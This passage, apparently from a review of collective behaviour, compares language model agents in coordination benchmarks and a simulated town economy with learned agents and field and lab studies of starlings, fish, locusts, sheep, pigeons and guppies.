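| 2–3 | Direction only | 9.3 | 6.7–9.0 |
| 10–17 | Direction and size | 11.1 | 11.6–15.0 |
| 10–17 | Direction only | 12.9 | 12.4–14.6 |

When groups were small and learned only the direction of their error, the models beat people. Learning the size of the error helped people at every group size, but it often made the models slower.

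Simple arithmetic suggests why more precise feedback makes a group do worse if every agent acts on all of it. Suppose three agents learn that their total is 12 too high, and each lowers its guess by 12. The total falls by 36 and is now 24 too low. If each then adds 24, the total rises by 72 and is 48 too high. When N agents each correct the whole error, it is multiplied by 1 − N every round, so its size doubles in a group of three and grows ninefold in a group of ten.

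The models in the experiment were less extreme than this. They made some allowance for the others' corrections, but too little. For each unit of error, their groups changed the total by 1.39 units on average, while human groups changed it by 0.77. If the total was 20 too high, a typical model group's next total would be about 8 too low, while a human group's would still be about 5 too high.

The language model agents also rarely left their guesses unchanged. In games with numerical feedback, 19% of people in large groups and 4% in small groups kept the same guess from start to finish. No language model agent ever did. People also needed fewer rounds as they played more games, but most of the models showed no clear improvement, even though their prompts contained the results of all previous games.

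Maini and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, with a reward for keeping its guess when it gave a coherent reason, and it kept its guess more often. Such training reduces the swings but does not by itself divide the work, because some members still have to change their guesses for the group to reach the target.

### Five tasks with local sight

The guessing game has no space and no messages. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence*, introduced SwarmBench, which tests language model agents on a grid under conditions closer to those of an ant or a fish. Each agent sees a 5×5 patch of cells around itself, remembers its last five rounds, and can send an anonymous message of up to 120 characters to agents within view. There are five tasks:

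- **Pursuit.** Surround a faster prey by blocking all four cells next to it.
- **Synchronization.** Get every agent's light into the same state, then switch them all to the opposite state, and so on.
- **Foraging.** Find food and carry it to a nest.
- **Flocking.** Arrange the group in a given shape, such as a hollow square.
- **Transport.** Push a heavy block out of the only exit, which takes at least five agents pushing the same way, and then leave.

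Ruan and colleagues ran 13 models from 2024 and 2025 five times on each task, without training them for it. These are the average scores of six of them:

| Model | Pursuit | Synchronization | Foraging | Flocking | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.8 | 3.4 | 5.8 | 9.4 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 9.6 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4 | 12.6 | 1.2 | 7.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 5.7 | 0 |
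| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 6.1 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 5.6 | 0 |

Scores are comparable only within a column, because the score for each task measures something different. The flocking scores are lenient because they measure the closest the group ever came to the target shape, compared with its random starting positions. A group that drifts towards the shape by accident and then away again keeps its points. The task also doesn't require the agents to travel together, so it tests formation more than flocking.

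Only o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored above zero on Transport, and the reported spread of their scores implies that each succeeded in only one run out of five. In one logged example, the agents agreed on a plan that couldn't work. By round 62 they were telling one another that they were ready to push the block left together, but they were gathering below it, and the rules allow a push to the left only from the block's right-hand side.

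Messages clearly influenced what agents did next, and on several tasks they predicted an agent's next action better than what the agent could see. But the content of the messages was only weakly related to the group's score. How the agents moved, such as whether they pushed together or spread out, was more strongly related to it. In Foraging, agents often crowded into the same narrow space and blocked one another, and larger groups did worse.

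Zou and colleagues provide newer results on three of the tasks. They trained a single policy, shared by all agents, to imitate decisions by GPT-4o. Along with its action and message, each agent can record a commitment and revise it when new evidence contradicts it. With 64 agents, the average scores were:

| | Pursuit | Foraging | Synchronization |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 7.00 | 2.86 | 0.00 |
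| Ordinary messages | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Trained shared policy | 8.23 | 4.33 | 4.20 |

Agents could earn most of the Pursuit score without messages, perhaps because 64 agents easily get in a prey's way. Ordinary messages made performance on Pursuit and Foraging much worse, but Synchronization was impossible without messages. The trained policy did best on all three tasks, although its agents are interchangeable and have no assigned roles. They can still act differently because each sees a different part of the grid. These scores are not comparable with those of Ruan and colleagues, whose groups were much smaller, or with those from another benchmark of the same name, *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests how well one model directs others.

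Earlier models could not do real flocking. In *Challenges Faced by Large Language Models in Solving Multi-Agent Flocking*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2024) told five GPT-3.5 Turbo agents to form a circle and keep their distance, but in nearly 60% of tests the agents gathered at a single point. GPT-3.5 Turbo is long out of date, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

### A town whose wages and prices stayed put

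*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) describes a simulation of a lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 762 businesses and 100 language model agents based on Qwen3.8-27B. The agents work shifts, buy food, talk and remember, and the program accounts for every rupee. Some agents own businesses and can change prices and wages.

The researchers compared towns that received 0.5 tourists per simulated hour with towns that received 6, over two simulated weeks, with eight runs of the quiet towns and nine of the busy ones:

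| | Busy towns compared with quiet ones |
|---|---|
| Tourist arrivals | 12 times as many |
| Business revenue | 4.62 times as much |
| Businesses with any sales | 1.50 times as many |
| Revenue per active business | 3.07 times as much |
| Wages paid | 1.03 times as much |
| Menu items repriced | 0.32%, compared with 0.27% |

The extra money therefore stayed with the businesses. In a separate test, the researchers gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents. Two weeks into the run, those agents still held about 97% of the money. Human households typically spend 20% to 50% of such a windfall.

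This may not be a failure of coordination. An owner has a reason to raise wages only if workers are scarce or might leave for a rival, and an agent with few needs has little reason to spend a gift. The researchers also concede that the design makes prices sticky. Agents used the tool for changing prices only about 18 times per run, out of some 28,000 actions, so owners may never have considered it. Regmi and colleagues suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when a shift is busy, but they did not test this. If a reminder made wages rise with demand, the problem would be that owners were overlooking the option.

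The agents' failure to adjust is clearer in their conversations. About 97% of invitations to talk failed, mostly because someone was already in too many conversations. The researchers chose this limit, but agents were told thousands of times that it had blocked an invitation and kept sending them at much the same rate.

### What the failures share

In most of these cases, each agent does what makes sense for its own situation but doesn't account enough for others doing the same. The midpoint is the right guess for a lone player, and the shortest path to the food is right for a lone forager. Both choices go wrong when all the agents reason the same way. The town fits this pattern less well, because its owners may have had nothing to gain from acting differently.

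Identical agents need more than reasoning about one another to take on different roles. Goldstone, Andrade-Lotero and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Specialized Roles Within Groups*, argue that roles emerge when each member complements what it expects the others to do. Language model agents already reason about the others. Maini and colleagues found many explanations that inferred other players' strategies, and Qwen3's agents got lost in such reasoning. But if ten identical agents all conclude that the others will guess high and that they should therefore guess low, all ten guess low. They also need something that makes their expectations or reactions differ, such as a persona, a private history or chance.

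Given such a difference, agents may not need to think about one another, at least in the guessing game. Roberts and Goldstone simulated agents that each draw a random step size, move in the direction the feedback indicates, and shorten their steps only when the feedback changes direction. These agents know nothing about what the others are doing. With directional feedback, they needed 10.3 rounds on average, compared with 10.5 for people. In every large group of students, at least one member tried to offset an expected overreaction by the rest, and the researchers' analysis indicates that the groups would have finished sooner if nobody had.

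## Where learned groups match animal groups and where they do not

Roberts and Goldstone's simulated players solved the guessing game in about as many rounds as students did, although only the students tried to anticipate one another. Two groups can therefore perform alike while their members do different things. Similarly, a simulated flock can look like a flock of starlings even if its members don't do what real starlings do.

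### Four kinds of match

A simulated group can resemble an animal group in four ways:

- **Group pattern.** The two groups have a similar shape, spacing or degree of alignment.
- **Response rule.** Individuals react to the same cues in the same way, for instance by turning towards the neighbour ahead.
- **Benefit.** Individuals gain the same thing from the behaviour, such as a lower risk of capture.
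- **Origin.** The behaviour arose through a similar process, such as selection over generations or learning within a lifetime.

The last three overlap with the questions that biologists, following Tinbergen, ask about any behaviour: how it works, what it is for, how it evolved and how it develops in an individual. *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (Lee, Wood and Wood, 2021) argues that models with hand-written rules are useful for studying function and evolution but poorly suited to studying mechanisms and development.

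A learned group can match an animal group in its patterns, its response rules, the benefits of its behaviour or the origin of that behaviour, and each kind of match needs different evidence. Researchers can compare patterns using recorded positions alone. To compare response rules, they have to find out what an individual does when its neighbours do something unusual. To compare benefits, they have to measure how animals fare with and without the behaviour, and to compare origins, they have to know something about the animals' upbringing or ancestry.

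### One pattern, many rules

A matching pattern is weak evidence for the other three kinds of match. Brambati and colleagues note that the polarisation of their trained flocks, about 0.95, is typical of wild starlings. But Charlesworth and Turner's agents followed a very different rule, keeping their future views varied, and reached 0.98.

Individuals can even become parallel without reacting to anyone's heading. Suppose a leader swims in a straight line at speed v, and a follower swims at the same speed, always steering straight at the leader. Let r be the distance between them and ψ the angle between their headings. The distance r changes at a rate of v cos ψ − v. The part of that distance that lies along the leader's course, r cos ψ, changes at a rate of v − v cos ψ. The two changes cancel out, so

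r(1 + cos ψ) = constant

If the two start side by side, 2 units apart, ψ is 90° and the constant is 2. As the follower swings in behind the leader, ψ shrinks towards 0 and r towards 1. The follower ends up almost exactly parallel to the leader and 1 unit behind it, although it steered only towards the leader's position. On video, it would seem to have copied the leader's course. Perna, Grégoire and Mann (2014) discuss this general difficulty of separating how animals respond to one another from where they are in *On the duality between interaction responses and mutual positions in flocking*.

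A pattern can also suggest a rule that the animals may not follow. When researchers chased homing pigeons with a robotic falcon, the birds turned away more often the closer it came. This pattern alone does not show that pigeons take their distance from the predator into account, though they may well do so. In *Self organization of collective escape in pigeon flocks* (2022), simulated pigeons ignored that distance and still produced the same pattern, because of how escape turns combined with coordination among flock members.

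Matching numbers need the same care, as the comparison of language model groups with Dunbar's number showed.

### How many neighbours a starling follows

For *Interaction Ruling Animal Collective Behaviour Depends on Topological rather than Metric Distance* (2007), Ballerini, Cabibbo and colleagues took stereo photographs of starlings over Rome's main railway station in the winter of 2005–06. They shot ten frames a second and reconstructed the birds' three-dimensional positions in ten flocking events, with up to 2,600 birds in a flock.

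Ballerini and colleagues inferred how starlings interact from the birds' positions. A starling's nearest neighbour is rarely directly ahead of or behind it, whereas distant birds are equally likely to be in any direction. The researchers measured how this unevenness fades with each successive neighbour, starting from the nearest. They took the point where it disappears as the limit of interaction, which was six or seven neighbours on average.

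The flocks differed greatly in density, which made it possible to compare two rules. The average distance to the nearest neighbour ranged from 0.68 metres in the densest flock to 1.51 metres in the sparsest. The number of birds within a fixed distance depends on the cube of this spacing, so a starling in the densest flock has about

(1.51 / 0.68)³ ≈ 11

times as many birds within a given distance as one in the sparsest. If starlings responded to every bird within a fixed distance, the number of neighbours they interact with should vary about as much. Ballerini and colleagues found no significant relation between that number and density. Instead, the range in metres grew as the flock became sparser.

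In a two-dimensional version of the Vicsek model, a simulated predator attacked flocks whose members followed either everyone within a fixed distance or a fixed number of neighbours. Flocks using the fixed-distance rule most often broke into five pieces, while those using the fixed-number rule most often stayed whole. This suggests that following a fixed number of neighbours may help a flock stay together under attack, though the evidence comes only from a simulation.

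The evidence from Rome is strong for a field study, but it comes from one species at one site, and nobody changed what a bird saw to test how it responded. It also doesn't explain why birds respond to six or seven neighbours in particular. Ballerini and colleagues suggest a limit on how many objects a bird can track, or a compromise between too little information and too much noise. *Starling Flock Networks Manage Uncertainty in Consensus at Low Cost* seeks an explanation in how well a flock can agree when each bird is uncertain about its neighbours.

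Simulated flock members often follow a similar number of neighbours at every density, as starlings do, because their designers built this in. Li and colleagues let each prey see at most six others, and the boids in Reynolds's *EvoFlock* react to the nearest seven. Brambati and colleagues define neighbours by bordering Voronoi cells, so their agents also keep their neighbours when the flock spreads out. None of these agents learned how many others to follow. A more informative experiment would let agents see everyone within a wide radius, penalise them for each neighbour they attend to, and test whether they settle on a similar number at every density.

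### Whether fish match each other's headings

In *Inferring the structure and dynamics of interactions in schooling fish*, Katz, Tunstrom and colleagues (2011) analysed the paths of golden shiners swimming in twos and threes. They mapped how a fish changes its speed and direction, on average, depending on its neighbours' positions and velocities. Changes in speed were a dominant part of the interaction, and they spread to fish both behind and ahead. The fish tended to copy the turns of those in front, but Katz and colleagues found that alignment arose from attraction and repulsion, with no evidence that the fish explicitly matched one another's orientation.

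A fish with two neighbours did not simply average the responses it would have made to each one alone. Many models of flocking, including Vicsek's, assume such averaging. The responses of fish in pairs still captured the general spatial structure of the interactions, which persisted in groups of 10 and 30.

Force maps based on neighbours' positions can't fully show which rules fish follow. According to *An examination of force maps targeted at orientation interactions in moving groups*, these maps show how a fish's velocity changes but don't separate the contributions of repulsion, alignment and attraction. An alignment response could therefore be present without being obvious in the map.

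Other studies do report alignment. Calovi, Litchinko and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling and modeling interactions in fish with burst-and-coast swimming*, found distinct alignment and attraction responses in fish that alternate between short bursts of swimming and gliding. Puy, Gimeno and colleagues (2024), in *Selective social interactions and speed-induced leadership in schooling fish*, combined experimental data with a simulation and concluded that fish tend to align only with neighbours that are faster than themselves. The findings may differ because the species differ as well as the methods, so there is no single rule for fish against which to compare learned groups.

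Durve and colleagues' agents learned to turn towards their neighbours' average heading. Some fish may follow a similar rule, but golden shiners apparently do not. Durve and colleagues' agents and those of Brambati and colleagues moved at constant speed, so they could not have learned the speed changes that matter so much to shiners. Li and colleagues' prey could vary their speed. But in Mi and colleagues' similar model, prey still formed compact groups when the researchers fixed their forward push at its maximum, so the simulated prey appear to hold together differently from shiners.

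### How locusts march together

Young desert locusts march across the ground in huge bands, and for years they were a leading example of Vicsek-style motion in nature. In an experiment by Buhl and colleagues, locusts in a ring-shaped arena seemed to switch from disordered to ordered marching as crowding increased, much as the Vicsek model predicts. Sayin, Couzin-Fuchs and colleagues, in *The behavioral mechanisms governing collective motion in swarming locusts* (*Science*, 2025), challenge both this link between crowding and order and the model's rule that individuals align with their neighbors.

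Locusts need vision to march with their band. Researchers first tested this in wild bands in Kenya in 2020. They clipped the antennae of some locusts to remove their sense of smell, painted over the eyes of others, and returned them to the band. Locusts that could not smell still marched with the others. Blinded locusts kept moving, but in random directions, even when bumping into neighbours in a dense band.

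In a real band, it is hard to tell whether a locust joins in because there are many others or because the others are moving in the same direction. Sayin and colleagues used virtual reality to vary the two separately. A real locust walked freely among projected virtual ones, whose density ranged from 1 to 64 per square metre and whose movement ranged from no common direction to perfect alignment. In 421 trials, the real locust's alignment with the band depended strongly on how well the virtual locusts were aligned with each other, but not significantly on their density. Even a few virtual locusts could draw it along if they all moved the same way. Sayin and colleagues then reanalysed Buhl and colleagues' data, allowing for statistical effects of group size, and again found no effect of density.

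A locust that travels with a band might be chasing its neighbours instead of copying their headings. To find out which, Sayin and colleagues placed 50 locusts, one at a time, midway between two virtual bands marching in the same direction. A locust that copied its neighbours' headings should have marched parallel to both bands, but the locusts mostly headed straight for one band or the other.

In another test, a locust followed two virtual locusts travelling side by side. When these were close together, it stayed between them, but beyond a certain separation it followed one or the other. Sayin and colleagues explain this with a "ring attractor", a model of brain activity in which cells arranged in a ring represent directions. Each visible neighbour excites the cells for its direction. Activity for nearby directions combines, so the locust heads between them, whereas activity for widely separated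 directions competes until only one direction remains. Simulated locusts with this mechanism can form ordered groups without an alignment rule.

One rival explanation is that locusts march together because they turn by reflex with any large moving scene. Bleichman, Yadav and Ayali (2023), in *Visual processing and collective motion-related decision-making in desert locusts*, found that tethered locusts are sensitive to how coherently a field of dots moves. Sayin and colleagues object that a tethered locust cannot change direction. The reflex is not enough to explain marching, because in their own tests only locusts reared in groups followed a virtual band, even though locusts reared alone turned with moving dots slightly more strongly.

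These results concern young locusts on foot, not flying adults. The test with two bands was also unnatural, because each virtual locust disappeared after a tenth of a second to stop the real one from locking on to a single target. But the test separates attraction from alignment much more directly than observations of a natural band could.

Among simulated groups, the closest match to this rule evolved in Olson and colleagues' studies of predation. Some of their prey followed the one directly ahead, and others turned until they saw another and then moved towards it. These prey evolved under attack by predators, so the rule may not have given them a similar benefit.

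### Sheep that crowd and pigeons that don't

If animals form selfish herds, they should move towards the middle of the group when a predator approaches. King and colleagues (2012) tested this by fitting 46 sheep with GPS backpacks and releasing a sheepdog. According to Scientific American's *Lambs on the Lam Suggest Selfishness Motivates Herd Behavior*, the sheep ran towards the centre of the flock in all three trials.

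This supports the movement rule that the selfish herd hypothesis predicts, but it does not yet show that sheep in the middle are safer, because the dog caught none. The sheep may also have been used to the dog, which was not hunting them.

In the pigeon experiment mentioned above, Sankey, Storms and colleagues (2021, *Absence of "selfish herd" dynamics in bird flocks under threat*) recorded 27 flights in which a remote-controlled model falcon chased a flock and 16 without a chase. The flocks had 8–10 or 27–34 birds, each with a GPS logger. From the logs, the researchers estimated how strongly each bird turned towards the flock's centre, towards its neighbours' heading and away from the falcon's direction of flight.

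The pigeons turned away from the falcon, but they were no more attracted to the flock's centre than in flights without a chase. They turned to align with their neighbours in both sets of flights. Alignment was slightly weaker during chases, but this difference disappeared when Sankey and colleagues excluded moments when the falcon was within 40 metres, a range at which some birds broke away from the flock. Farine (2021), in *Collective behaviour*, contrasts these findings with the classical prediction that threatened animals move towards others.

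Several differences between sheep and pigeons could explain the contrast. A pigeon can't stop in mid-air, and crowding may cause dangerous collisions. Sankey and colleagues tested the collision explanation by excluding moments when moving inwards would probably have caused one, and still found no extra attraction. They suggest that aligned birds escape more easily, because the flock flies faster and a bird can react to a neighbour's turn without having seen the falcon itself, but they did not measure this benefit. Tracking the falcon and the rest of the flock at once might also be too demanding.

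Fish have shown selfish-herd behaviour in tanks, but Sankey and colleagues point out that tank walls may favour crowding, since an aligned school would soon run into them. Boundaries also affected Li and colleagues' simulated prey, which flocked on a wrap-around square but tended to swirl in a walled enclosure. Whether a simulated group matches an animal group can therefore depend on a boundary that the animals never encounter.

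Prey that crowd together, like those in Olson and colleagues' simulations, broadly resemble sheep, while Li and colleagues' prey, which changed mainly in alignment, are more like pigeons. The pigeons aligned even without a falcon present, as the trained prey did without predators. But this similarity is only in the pattern of behavior. Pigeons have a home to fly to, while the prey may have aligned because they responded in the same way to unfamiliar input.

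Testing whether coordination benefits prey requires a predator whose behaviour the researchers did not program. In *Predatory Fish Select for Coordinated Collective Motion in Virtual Prey*, Ioannou, Guttal and Couzin (2012) let live fish hunt simulated prey and found that the fish attacked prey less often when they moved in a coordinated way. The advantage of coordination therefore came from how real predators hunt, not from a formula like the one in Olson and colleagues' study of confusion. The fish's choices can show that predators exert this kind of selection, but not that it caused real schools to evolve.

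### Agents that learn to march like locusts

Ried, Müller and Briegel (2017), in *Modelling collective motion based on the principle of agency*, built learning agents to reproduce Buhl and colleagues' experiment. The agents move around a ring of 80 positions. Each agent perceives whether more neighbours within 5 positions are moving in its direction or the opposite one, then continues or turns around. It learns by Projective Simulation and receives a reward of 1 if it is then moving in the same direction as most of its neighbours.

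The agents learned to follow the majority within about a hundred steps. A group of 10 then moved without a common direction, a group of 40 moved together but occasionally reversed, and a group of 70 kept the same direction for long periods. The earlier locust experiments had reported the same three regimes.

The three group regimes were emergent, since the same reward and learning rule produced all of them, but the agents' alignment with their neighbours was not, because they were rewarded for it. However, changes in the agents could have effects similar to changes in density. When Ried and colleagues gave the agents fixed responses and made them follow the majority more decisively, the effect was much like that of adding agents. When learning agents never forgot, even a group of ten stayed aligned for long periods.

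Sayin and colleagues' results weaken the match further. If alignment in the original data doesn't depend on density, the model reproduced a relationship that real locusts may not have. The model could still match locusts in how often groups reverse, which is a separate matter. The ring also makes the rules hard to tell apart, because in an orderly crowd moving around it, chasing the neighbour ahead and copying its direction lead to the same action.

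### Newborn agents that see only images

Lee and colleagues tried to match how a young animal comes to join a group. Their ten agents, with bodies modelled on newborn birds, received only 96-by-96-pixel images from a head-mounted camera. This input did not include the neighbours' positions or mark which parts of an image showed a neighbour.

The agents received no reward for food, safety or company. Each had one network that learned to predict what the agent would see after its next action, and another that chose actions. The second network's reward was the first network's prediction error, minus a small penalty for moving. An agent therefore sought out whatever it could not yet predict. Other agents were the least predictable things in the room, so Lee and colleagues expected this form of curiosity to draw the agents together.

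After 1,000 training episodes of 1,000 steps, the researchers switched learning off and measured the Clark–Evans index, which is 1 for random scatter and lower for clustering. The trained agents scored 0.22, compared with about 0.85 for agents that chose actions at random. In a more realistic scene with grass, trees and mountains, the index was 0.40 for agents raised together and 1.19 for agents raised alone. Both sets of agents had the same kind of body and network, so grouping depended on experience with others.

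Each agent had its own network, started from different random weights and learned from its own experience, which makes this study closer to animal development than most. Switching learning off also resembles the short period early in life when some young birds form a lasting attachment to those around them. But the result depends on this switch, because an agent that kept learning would continue to look for something less predictable. Lee and colleagues measured grouping, not parallel motion. Their experiment shows that curiosity can draw newborns together, but it does not show that this happens in chicks.

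### A robot fish as a test

Most comparisons with animals use recordings, so the animal never reacts to the model. Hocke, Gerken and colleagues (2026), in *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior*, put a robot in the tank instead. They took four models of how a guppy responds to a companion:

- A simple model that always follows.
- A model with zones of repulsion, alignment and attraction.
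- A model in which social forces act on the fish.
- A neural network trained on recorded guppy movements.

For each model, a simulated robot learned from rewards to lead the simulated fish to a series of goals. Hocke and colleagues then gave the same policy to a real robot, a 3D-printed guppy pulled by a magnet under the tank, and ran 18 trials of 15 minutes with live guppies. If a model is accurate, a policy trained on it should produce similar results with simulated and live fish.

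They measured the gap between simulation and reality as the average amount each trial's goal count would have to change to turn one set of results into the other. If two simulated trials reached 10 and 20 goals and two live trials reached 14 and 26, the gap would be (4 + 6)/2 = 5.

| Model of the guppy | Gap in goals reached | Average rank on nine other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 51.3 | 3.56 |
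| Zones | 34.9 | 3.11 |
| Social forces | 29.9 | 2.11 |
| Neural network | 7.8 | 1.22 |

The gaps are not fully comparable, because the simulated tasks differed in difficulty. The simulated fish that always follows took about 15 seconds to reach a goal, which allows around 60 goals in a trial, and a live fish that ignored the robot would fall far short of that. The simulated fish controlled by the neural network took 72 seconds on average, so a live fish could not fall as far short. Other measures, such as distance, speed and turning, avoid this problem and rank the models in the same order.

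Even the best model left a clear gap, whereas the gap never exceeded 1.22 when Hocke and colleagues tested policies in simulation on the models that had trained them. The simulated fish in all four models faced the robot too much, and none stayed motionless for long periods as real guppies do. The live fish also differed from one another much more than the simulated fish did, with some following the robot closely throughout and others mostly keeping away.

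The experiment's main strength is that it tests response rules by intervention. But the learner is the robot, and the best guppy model learned by copying recordings, so the experiment doesn't show that guppies' social behaviour would emerge from a reward for survival or food. Researchers could test that with the same method, by training simulated guppies on such a reward, training a robot to lead them, and trying the robot on live fish.

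### What the simulated groups leave out

In many simulated groups, all members follow the same policy, as do Monter and colleagues' agents and the members of each species in Li and colleagues' model. As with the honeybees, which share one table of responses, no member can adopt a different policy and exploit the rest. Researchers could test whether a behaviour withstands such exploitation by adding a learner with its own network to the trained group. Identical agents also lack the large individual differences seen among the live guppies.

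Agents such as Tsutsui and colleagues' predators get much more practice in training than an animal gets in its lifetime, and the consequences of failure can also differ. Being caught usually kills an animal, but a simulated prey may lose only a point, which can distort the trade-off between effort and danger. An agent that saves 0.3 points of effort by accepting a 20% chance of losing 1 point gains 0.1 points on average, whereas an animal that risked death at those odds to save a little energy would be worse off.

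Researchers also design most of the rewards. When they reward agents for keeping neighbours, they assume that being in a group is valuable. Even when they reward survival, they decide how to weigh danger against effort.

Simulated bodies omit the extra effort of moving in a group, as well as physical limits. Sankey and colleagues cite evidence that flying with just one other bird raises a pigeon's work rate by 18%. A simulation that leaves out this effort may therefore exaggerate how readily groups form. Most models also omit hunger and kinship, though Chaturvedi and colleagues' foragers and Taylor-Davies and colleagues' parents are exceptions. Perna and colleagues note that the same group of animals can form different patterns depending on hunger or the presence of a predator. *Behavioural plasticity and the transition to order in jackdaw flocks* also raises the possibility that animals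 switch between different kinds of rule, such as following a fixed number of neighbours or everyone within a fixed distance. A trained policy that matches a species in one situation may therefore fail to match it in another.

### When learning can stand for evolution

Researchers who train agents reply to some of these objections. Ried and colleagues accept that a locust learns little in its lifetime, and treat each simulated individual as a stand-in for whole generations. López-Incera and colleagues make the same argument for their honeybees. On this view, learning and natural selection both make successful behaviours more common, so the details of the process matter less than the resulting behaviour.

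The mathematics supports the reply in simple cases. Let p be the share of a population that inherits some behaviour, f the average number of offspring of those animals, and f̄ the average for the whole population. In one generation, selection changes p by

Δp = p(f − f̄) / f̄

Now let p be the probability that a learner chooses that behaviour. If it uses Projective Simulation without forgetting, and the weights for the current percept add up to a large total H, the average change after one round is about

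Δp ≈ p(R − R̄) / H

where R is the average reward for the behaviour and R̄ the average over everything the learner does. If p is 0.1, the behaviour yields 1.2 and the alternative yields 1, the overall average is 1.02. Selection raises p to about 0.118 in one generation. A learner with H = 20 raises it to about 0.101 in one round. The speeds differ, but both processes favour the same behaviour.

The reply holds only if the reward ranks behaviours as reproductive success would and is based on the welfare of whatever natural selection acts on. Rewarding the welfare of the whole colony may suit a model of honeybee workers, which defend a shared nest, but a group reward would be misleading for unrelated prey. Ried and colleagues' reward for matching neighbours is justified only if matching improved the locusts' reproductive success.

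The argument is also weaker when there is more than one stable outcome. Sankey and colleagues describe simulations by Wood and Ackland in which prey evolved either strong alignment or strong attraction to the group's centre, and neither type could necessarily displace the other. Learning might produce one type and evolution the other, depending on where each began. Even when both produce the same result, the course of training is weak evidence of the order in which a species acquired its habits.

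Laan, Gil de Sagredo and de Polavieja (2017), in *Signatures of optimal control in pairs of schooling zebrafish*, show how to test this kind of argument. They calculated the fastest way for two fish to form a moving pair, given how fish swim. The resulting rule correctly predicted how zebrafish respond to each other, including how attraction changes with each fish's speed. All of the model's parameters can come from experiments that don't measure social behaviour, so the researchers did not need to adjust them to produce the match. The model still assumes that the fish's goal is to form a pair quickly, but the result shows that optimisation can predict a response rule as well as a pattern.

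### Which mechanisms match in which way

The table compares the main mechanisms with the animal evidence. "Built in" means the researchers supplied the feature, so its presence is not evidence of a match.

| Mechanism in simulation | Group pattern | Response rule | Benefit | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping neighbours at a suitable distance (Durve; Brambati and colleagues) | Aligned, like starlings | Possible for some fish; doubtful for golden shiners and locusts | Built in | Untested |
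| Moving to safer places in the group (Monter; Olson) | Compact, like threatened sheep, unlike chased pigeons | Partial match with sheep | Built into the reward or the attacks | Selection in Olson's model; not compared with a species |
| Confusing a predator (Olson) | Cohesive; alignment not reported | Some prey follow the one ahead, as locusts do | Built in; live fish favour coordinated prey, but the reason may differ | Selection on groups of clones |
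| Fleeing from predators (Li; Mi) | Aligned, like pigeons | Pigeons also turn away; response to neighbours uncertain | Not measured | Training with a shared network |
| Taking different roles in a hunt (Tsutsui) | One chases and one blocks, as in some animals | Unknown | Shared reward built in | A million practice hunts |
| Stinging to defend the colony (López-Incera) | Not the main comparison | Stinging rises and then falls with alarm scent, as in bees | Colony survival, a plausible choice | Learning stands for selection |
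| Joining the majority on a ring (Ried and colleagues) | Matches earlier locust data, now in dispute | Doubtful | Built in | Learning stands for selection |
| Curiosity about others (Lee and colleagues) | Clustered | Not compared with animals | None claimed | Partial match with early learning |
| Copying recorded guppies (Hocke and colleagues) | Too little variation between individuals | Best of four models with live fish | Not studied | Not studied |
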